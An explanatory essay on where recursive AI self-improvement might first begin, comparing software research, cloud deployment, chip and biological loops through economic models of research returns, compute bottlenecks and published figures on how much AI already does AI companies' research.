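# Where recursive self-improvement of AI would first occur: software research, cloud deployments, chips or biology

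## What a self-improvement loop is, and what "first" means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes the simplest form, in which one AI designs a better AI, that AI designs a better one, and so on. The idea dates from the 1960s and stayed speculative for decades, but AI companies have now begun to pursue it.

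Recursive self-improvement could start in several places. AI could do the software research inside AI companies. Models deployed on cloud servers could improve through use. AI could design better chips or build more of them. Some people have looked to biology instead: enhanced humans, computer emulations of human brains, or computers made of living neurons. It helps to define a loop before asking which would come first, because "where" and "first" can each mean several things.

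### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

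Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since there is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he guessed that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

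The weak point in Good's argument is "unquestionably", because a machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, and the next improvement might be much harder to find. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). That might be true, but it doesn't follow from Good's definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses economic models to show how the explosion can fail to happen even after AI takes over the research. Ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, or the work may stall for lack of people, computing power or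 data.

Good also did not specify where self-improvement would start. He wrote that a machine could improve itself "by acquiring new equipment", and that the early builders might conceivably use DNA. He expected people and computers working closely together to do the best intellectual work until the first ultraintelligent machine existed.

### What deserves the name

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised it, meant something more specific than a chain of machines. His "seed AI" would understand and rewrite its own workings, and doing so would make it better at rewriting them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this history and gives the strictest version, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. This program may change any part of its own code, but only if it first proves that the change is beneficial.

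Most people now use the phrase far more loosely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. He includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out and cases where an AI builds an entirely new system. On this reading, "self" does not refer to a particular machine. A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the word purely structural, meaning only that the process feeds back into itself.

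Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that this loses an important distinction. Today's AI systems have no special insight into how they work, so an automated researcher at an AI company would mostly curate data, tune settings and build training tasks, as human researchers do. Lermen expects a system that really understood and edited its own thinking to improve very fast, and automated research to be slower and to derail more easily. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, calls it the easy case when GPT-5 trains GPT-6 from scratch, and the hard case, perhaps impossible for neural networks, when GPT-5 makes itself more efficient without losing anything it had learned.

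Lermen is right about the history of the phrase, and the point about speed is serious. But the narrow meaning doesn't help us ask where the process would start, because the definition already excludes some of the candidates. A chip factory run by AI could never count, however much it sped up AI progress, because it doesn't rewrite how an AI thinks. The broad meaning is also closer to Good's idea of machines that design other machines.

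People also disagree about how much of the work AI must do for the process to count as recursive self-improvement. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserved the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote "We are not there yet" in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*. The two companies may agree on the facts and define the term differently. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found the usage so muddled that they stopped using the term for technical purposes and asked instead how strong the feedback is.

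### One trip around the loop

In a self-improvement loop, an AI does some research or engineering, and the resulting changes make the AI better or increase the number of copies running. The AI then does more research or engineering.

The second stage has several versions, which differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is to change the program around the model, often called the harness or scaffold, which gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one system, STOP, that does this and leaves the model unchanged. Another, the Darwin Gödel Machine, drops Schmidhuber's requirement of proof and instead tests changes to itself, keeping an archive of varied versions to build on. An AI might also adjust its weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, or improve the training method so that the next model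 comes out better or sooner. Or it might leave the software alone and improve the chips, or arrange for more of them.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, divides AI self-improvement into three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production. Cloud deployment and biology also fit this framework.

| Starting place | What the work changes | How the improvement gets back to AI research |
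|---|---|---|
| Software research inside AI companies (software loop) | The harness, weights, training data or training method | The company modifies or retrains the model and gives it more research |
| Cloud deployments (deployment loop) | What a model learns from use, or how well the servers run | The updated model, or extra copies of it, take on more work |
| Chips: better ones (chip technology loop) | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Factories adopt the new technology and print chips, which train and run better AI |
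| Chips: more of them (chip production loop) | The number of chips, chip factories and power supplies | Robots and builders finish the factories, whose chips train and run more AI |
| Biology (biological route) | Human brains, emulated brains or living neurons in computers | The enhanced people or new minds work on the next generation |

The return to work is the stage that people most often take for granted. Yudkowsky gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. A compiler that optimises itself gets faster once and then can't improve itself any further. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he proposed distinguishing strong loops from weak ones by changing the output and seeing whether the rate of progress changes. Suppose Intel's chip engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, or received computers from ten years in the future. Yudkowsky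 guessed that the time needed to double the power of chips would go from eighteen months to nineteen with the old computers, or to seventeen with the future ones. (A commenter objected that modern chips are too complex to design on old machines.) Now suppose the engineers are emulated brains running on the chips they make. Chips from six doublings ahead would make them think 64 times as fast, and progress would speed up by the same factor.

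The economist Robin Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was conflating a circle of causes that each encourage the next with growth that accelerates. Hanson was right that many such circles never accelerate, so we can infer little about a loop's strength from its existence.

An AI agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving agents. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the agent from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. A fixed improver can produce better and better agents for a while without becoming any better at improving them.

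### Three meanings of "where"

If an American company's model, running on rented servers in Ireland, finds a better chip layout and a factory in Taiwan makes the chip, where does the loop run?

One answer is the chip, because it was the part of the system that changed. Another is the American company that ran the work, in an Irish data centre. If the question is about countries, three are candidates, and each has some power to interrupt the process.

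The table sorts the loops by the first answer, which matters most for cloud deployment because nearly all AI work happens in data centres. If research agents on rented servers invent a better training method, that is part of the software loop even though it happens in the cloud. An improvement belongs to the deployment loop only if it comes from models in use or from running the servers.

Sites and organisations are harder to define than parts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, which may include people, laboratories, computers and the procedures for testing new models. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) questions what the "self" is supposed to be, and notes that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary. A supplier's better chip counts as outside help if the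 boundary includes only the company using it, but as part of the loop if the boundary also includes the company's suppliers.

### Measuring a loop

To compare better algorithms with more chips, researchers use **effective compute**, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. For that one task, a chip in 2026 does the work of 700 identical chips in 2019. An **order of magnitude** is a factor of ten, so this is a gain of a little under three orders of magnitude. A company that also had ten times as many chips would gain another order of magnitude of effective compute.

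**Generation time** is the time a loop takes to complete one cycle. Ord compares it to the delay when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are thirty metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. Each step takes months if the loop includes training a new model, and years if it includes building a chip factory. Generation time is different from doubling time. A loop that doubles its output in each one-month cycle has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples its output in each two-month cycle, but half the generation time.

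The last quantity is the **returns to research effort**, written **r**, which is the number of times output doubles when research input, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips, so each doubling of software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also that the first doubling takes twelve months.

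If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the workforce has doubled, so the work takes only 0.89 times as long. The second doubling takes 10.7 months and the fifth takes 7.6. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs about 2.38 times as much research as the one before, which is more than a doubled workforce can make up for. The second doubling takes 14.3 months and the fifth takes 24.

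At r = 1 the two effects cancel and progress is steady. Above 1, a fully automated loop speeds up; below 1 it still makes progress, perhaps faster than human researchers would, but it slows down. The figure of 1.2 is the central estimate for software that Forethought cites, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence allows either case. (Ord's r is a different quantity, a power in a growth equation, though its threshold is also 1.)

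**Self-sustaining acceleration** means that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. If it compresses years of progress into months or less, it is an **intelligence explosion**. Some economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, use that phrase more strictly, to mean that capabilities in a mathematical model reach infinity in finite time.

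### Three meanings of "first"

In the loosest sense, the first loop is the first one that ran with human help, which has already happened. Ord points to two software examples: AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016, and AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. If any computer that helps to design a better computer counts, then the first loop was in chips, decades earlier.

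It is harder to say which loop will first run without human help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. But there are degrees of running without human help. Ajeya Cotra, whose definitions Cunningham collects, uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a field going alone. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the field more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. A company that reached adequacy in AI research could still sensibly keep its staff, because the loop would run slower without them.

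The third question is which loop first reaches self-sustaining acceleration. A loop could reach it before full automation, because the definition rules out growth in human labour but allows a fixed number of people to keep working while AI progress speeds up. Full automation doesn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration either, as the example with r at 0.8 shows.

So which loop comes first can depend on what "first" means. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip technology, then chip production. Yet its rough odds that each loop, once automated, would accelerate on its own are higher for the later loops: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Doubling the number of robots that build robots roughly doubles their output, while software researchers may run short of good ideas. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible,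 AI automates software research and then chip research without either setting off an acceleration, which begins only after robots are building the factories as well.

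## Software research inside AI companies

In the software loop, AI improves the code, training methods and data behind AI models while the stock of chips stays the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this loop because AI is quickly getting better at the work, and because a company can put an improved model back to work almost immediately. Better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. The paper forecasts that AI will take over most AI research within a few years. There is little evidence on whether progress would then keep accelerating.

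### The steps of the loop

The loop starts with an idea, such as a new architecture (the way a model's parts connect), a more efficient training algorithm, a better data filter or an improved harness. AI can already propose such ideas. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes the AI Scientist, an automated research system that begins by writing proposals that resemble a paper's abstract, with a problem, a method and expected results.

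Next, the AI Scientist turns the idea into code and tests it. It first runs a small test to see whether the idea works at all, then tunes the settings, then runs the main experiments. It finishes with ablations, which remove parts of the method to find out which ones matter. It explores many variants in parallel, and after each stage a language model picks the most promising one to develop further. One of the resulting papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can be less demanding than the main conference.

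AI companies also test ideas on small models, because testing everything at full size would cost far too much. They hope that a gain on a small model will carry over to a large one. Sometimes this works very well. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But experiments still take a lot of computing power in total. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

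Successful ideas go into the next model, whose training can take three months or more. The company then uses that model for research. Some improvements, such as a better harness or a faster way to run an existing model, help straight away because they don't require a long training run.

Recursive self-improvement already happens on a small scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on language models, which found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. That saving is too small to set off an intelligence explosion.

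### How many AI researchers a company could run

Once a model can do a researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate the number of copies by dividing the amount of text a company can generate in a day by the amount that represents one day of research.

OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens would cover the work of 20 million researchers. If a day's research takes up to ten times more or fewer tokens, the number is between 2 million and 200 million. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

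This estimate is for what the chips could support if all of them were used for research, but many currently serve customers. It also assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that the first such systems might be much more expensive. If an AI needs thousands of seconds to match one second of human thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the cost to fall quickly afterwards, so that AI would soon contribute far more research labour than humans.

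### When the loop accelerates

Even if a workforce of millions made progress jump, the jump might happen only once. To find out whether progress would keep accelerating, Chan and colleagues use a formula that economists developed for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, for example how much a company can get out of a given chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which A grows. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, it makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

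The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers keeps improving software by the same percentage each year. If β is 1, the same group adds the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage gain halves every time software quality doubles.

Now suppose again that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The research labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E gives

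dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (kA)^λ = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. If β is positive, this means that r, the returns to research effort (λ/β), must be greater than 1.

The step E = kA is harder to accept when better software means a smarter AI than when it means more copies of the same AI, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, which they call "potentially questionable". The true increase could be smaller or larger. It would be larger if even a huge number of mediocre researchers could never do what one genius can.

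Their worked example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from historical estimates for three fields of AI, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements have recently taken to double the efficiency of training. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about sixteen days. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

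If the calculation continues, infinitely many more doublings fit into the next two months. That can't happen, and Chan and colleagues say the formula breaks down in this limit. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, hardware speed is limited, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The formula is much more useful for judging whether progress will speed up from here than for predicting where it will end.

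The 17-month figure is also sensitive to λ. A value of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to believe. Keeping r at 1.39 but setting λ to 1 raises the figure to about 23 months.

### What history suggests about r

No company has handed all its research to AI, so nobody can observe r in a fully automated loop. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) instead estimates r from the record of human research in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error). It measures research effort in each field by the number of published papers, and output by existing estimates of how fast the software became more efficient. It then searches for the values of λ and β that best fit the two trends.

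The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields. But the 90% intervals were wide, and only the one for language models (1.07 to 3.21) was entirely above 1. The other two were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

Papers are a poor measure of the work that goes into a commercial AI model, so Ho and Whitfill also tried a method based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency for language models tripled each year. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because it took about that share of research spending. If staff get the remaining third, r comes out at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

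Eth and Davidson gathered estimates from a wider range of software, most of them from the research group Epoch AI:

| Software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |
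| Algorithms in general | about 4, very roughly |

They give the most weight to image recognition because it is the field in the table closest to frontier AI. They then raise the estimate by up to a factor of two for each of two things that the efficiency data mostly leave out. One is work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better harnesses. The other is new abilities, which have made AI far more useful over the past decade than doing old tasks more efficiently has. This brings r to between 1 and 4. But the historical data come from years when computing power was growing fast, and in a pure software loop it wouldn't grow at all, so they settle on a lower range of 0.5 to 2.

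The downward correction might need to be bigger, because some software gains would not exist without growing computing power. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, helps large models much more than small ones. If researchers keep inventing methods that suit the next size of model, then some of what looks like software progress depends on chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise AI capabilities only up to a ceiling set by the computing power available for training. In that case, an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would stop making progress at the ceiling, even if historical data had suggested that its research would bring high returns.

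Measurement errors can also make estimates of r too low. Language model developers use ideas from computer vision and from universities, and neither of Ho and Whitfill's measures captures all of that work. University research probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would shrink the measured increase in effort behind the same software progress, which implies a higher r.

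So r could easily be above or below 1. That matters a great deal in the long run, but less in the first year. Eth and Davidson work through a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The loop is slowing down, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year, starting from AI that can already do AI research by itself.

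### Experiments need computing power

The most serious objection to the software loop is that research also requires computing power to run experiments. If an AI company had 20 million automated researchers but no extra chips, they would have to wait their turn to run experiments. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating AI research alone probably wouldn't accelerate progress, partly because computing power is scarce.

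How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Economists measure this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and a company short of chips can compensate with more thinking. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra thinking eventually stops helping unless the company also gets more chips.

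Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is above 1, the loop accelerates under the familiar condition that λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

At exactly 1, the shortage of chips weakens the loop without stopping it, and r has to be multiplied by labour's share of the research, which Ho and Whitfill put at about one-third. This brings all their central estimates of r well below 1, so a fairly ordinary assumption about computing power is enough to reverse the result.

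Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A large increase in computing power per employee in response would suggest that the two are good substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because useful experiments may have to get bigger as models do. Although computing had become cheaper, the cost of an experiment that size had risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

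Neither estimate is very reliable. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu estimated some of the wages from job adverts and salary websites. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing used for training. This is a particular problem for the second estimate, because the number of large experiments in the data then never changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing goes to experiments, which looks very different from one-third, although the two figures may rest on different definitions of research computing.

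People who expect an explosion reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a company can train a model of a given quality with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Both inputs to research then grow together, and the condition goes back to λ greater than β. Eth and Davidson give the example of algorithms improving until a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, at which point every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

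That works if experiments of that size are still worth running. But by then the company will have moved on to far more capable models, and training them will still take all its chips. If useful experiments have to grow with the best models, better software makes both the experiments and the final training run more efficient, and the company can run the same number of large experiments as before.

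The alternative is to learn more from small experiments. Automated researchers could plan them more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts, and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on harnesses and fine-tuning, which need less computing. This would help, but in Whitfill and Wu's model a one-off improvement doesn't change the condition for acceleration. If researchers learn to draw conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand with the computing that one used to take, but then computing limits them again. To escape that limit, they would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments. Perhaps automated researchers would, but nobody has shown this.

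Software progress could speed up greatly before computing power limits it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by Tom Davidson, considers a standard formula in which labour and computing are mild complements. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast as it is today. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, were close to zero, the maximum would be close to today's pace.

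Ho and Whitfill think experiments could settle more of this than further modelling. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group achieves, or check how often a method that works on small models also works on large ones. But tests at the largest scale need the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

### Dividing the work among millions

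A large research workforce also has to find enough different things to do. The formula allows for some wasted effort through λ, but it has no upper limit: enough researchers can make progress as fast as you like. Suppose a company goes from 5,000 human researchers to 20 million automated ones, a 4,000-fold increase. With λ at 1.40, progress would become about 110,000 times as fast, and software that used to take 4.5 months to double would double in under two minutes. (The 17-month example avoids this absurdity by starting at today's pace, which means that it also leaves out whatever real jump would come from the larger workforce.)

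Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this missing limit on parallel research matters. In his example, no number of engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them do more of this at once, but the tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can do useful work.

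Some calculations in an AI experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Researchers also need to choose different projects and learn from each other's results. Trammell warns that copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have.

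The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If the tools for dividing up research improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the earlier condition on r still applies. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the software improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may give a higher growth rate that never accelerates. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

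AI researchers would probably be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows, copies can share code and experimental records without years of training, and they won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell accepts this and expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. He also expects that companies could eventually train teams of AIs to think more differently from one another than human teams do. But he argues that a workforce that keeps doubling will still reach a limit on how many researchers can usefully work together, unless that limit keeps rising too.

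Hardly anyone has studied how quickly duplicated work increases as more AI agents are added. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and recording when the duplication starts. Unlike a test of frontier training methods, this experiment wouldn't need a frontier training run.

### Data, and the tasks AI can't do

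Models need data as well as computing power, and the supply of human writing is limited. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is already better than they are.

AI companies have partly got around this in mathematics and programming. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the results. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI can change a training program, run it, and see whether the resulting model learns faster. In biology and many other fields, checking an answer may require a slow, expensive physical experiment.

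A software explosion could therefore be uneven. The self-improvement loop needs only narrow abilities, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms and at other tasks that are easy to check, while its broader abilities lag behind.

It is unclear how much of past software progress came from better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it did. If he is right, an explosion is less likely, because better algorithms alone would achieve less than the historical record suggests. But AI can also improve data by filtering it, checking it and building new training tasks, so the need for better data would stop the loop only if improving the data depends on something AI can't supply.

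A similar problem arises if AI speeds up some parts of the research but not others. Suppose that two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's share to zero, the total would fall only by half. Progress would surge and then stall, in what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". They expect such spurts because AI will probably be best at the parts of training where results are easy to check. Making a model run efficiently on its chips is a likely example, but the possible gains are limited. If a program already uses 50% of what a chip can do, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast.

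The loop continues if AI learns to do the neglected parts before they become the bottleneck. In a model of both software and hardware, Davidson and three economists found that fast enough automation could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But as Chan and colleagues say, there are no good data on which research tasks will stay difficult for AI, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest of the work.

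### Waiting for the next model

Training takes time even when a company has the ideas, chips and data it needs. In the worked example, the third doubling of software takes 2.6 months, already less than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about sixteen days. If gains reached the research workforce only through new models trained from scratch, progress would fall behind the example's schedule within the first year.

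The company could instead keep improving the same model through fine-tuning, better harnesses and more efficient ways to run it. It could also shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson give the example of training becoming 30 times as efficient. The company could then finish training in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain to spend on a more capable model. They note that companies choose the length of a run by weighing the cost of chips against the value of finishing early, and that during an explosion a model that took three months to train might be out of date before it was ready. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

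Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to make the model more capable. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time between generations shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large the improvements are. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this. A company stuck with three-month training runs, for example, would get four new generations a year, and its progress would accelerate only if each were a bigger step than the last. But Liu and colleagues caution that a few generations of improvement, even in the ability to improve, don't establish that the gains will keep compounding.

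## What measurements of AI research show so far

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of the software loop already runs. The figures cover three quantities: the share of research work that AI does, how much faster researchers work with AI, and how much faster AI itself improves. Only the last shows whether the loop is speeding up, since AI can do a very large share of a company's research while hardly accelerating AI progress.

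### How a large share can go with a small speed-up

Take a researcher who works 40 hours a week, spending 16 hours writing code and 24 choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. Her company gives her an AI that writes 80% of her code. She still has to write the rest and check the AI's work, so coding now takes 6 hours instead of 16. She finishes a week's work in 30 hours, which makes her a third faster.

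The company's research speeds up by less, because it also needs chips for experiments and has no more than before. Suppose labour counts for one-third of research, the share that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. Making every researcher a third faster then raises the pace of software progress by about 10%, since 1.33 to the power of one-third is 1.10. If half of all improvement in AI comes from bigger training runs and half from better software, total progress speeds up by about 5%.

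Real researchers would do somewhat better than this, because they would shift their time towards work that AI speeds up. But AI's share of the work can also rise without much benefit to research. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have happened, so the company did not gain four years of research, even though the fixes all count towards Claude's share of the code.

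### How much of the work AI does

By Anthropic's count, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged (accepted) into the company's own software by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Merged code has at least passed some kind of review, which matters because AI code that passes automatic tests often isn't good enough to use. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing solutions that recent agents wrote for a popular coding benchmark. Many staff at Anthropic thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026.

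A later figure measures research more directly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), this means Claude can do most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, with people still supervising. The figure doesn't show that a quarter of Anthropic's research could continue without people, who still set the goals and may be handing over the easier tasks.

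OpenAI and Google have mostly described where they use AI. In a statement published for Chan and colleagues' readers, OpenAI said that agents help train, evaluate and secure its future models. Google said it uses AI for almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But experienced researchers can still solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems that GPT-6 can't, even if it takes them hours or days.

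Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI made the remaining 12% or so alone. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 26%, because Google DeepMind counted code changes and Anthropic counted research and development work.

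### How much faster researchers work

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the number still implies a large speed-up. If a line of code is as good and as compact as it used to be, the gain from coding agents alone is more than twofold under standard economic models. In a simple formula where coding counts for one-third of a researcher's output, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. But if AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

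In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, as with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold speed-up would mean Anthropic could do equally well without any AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outsider's guess that the speed-up of research engineering was about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic before the Mythos announcement.

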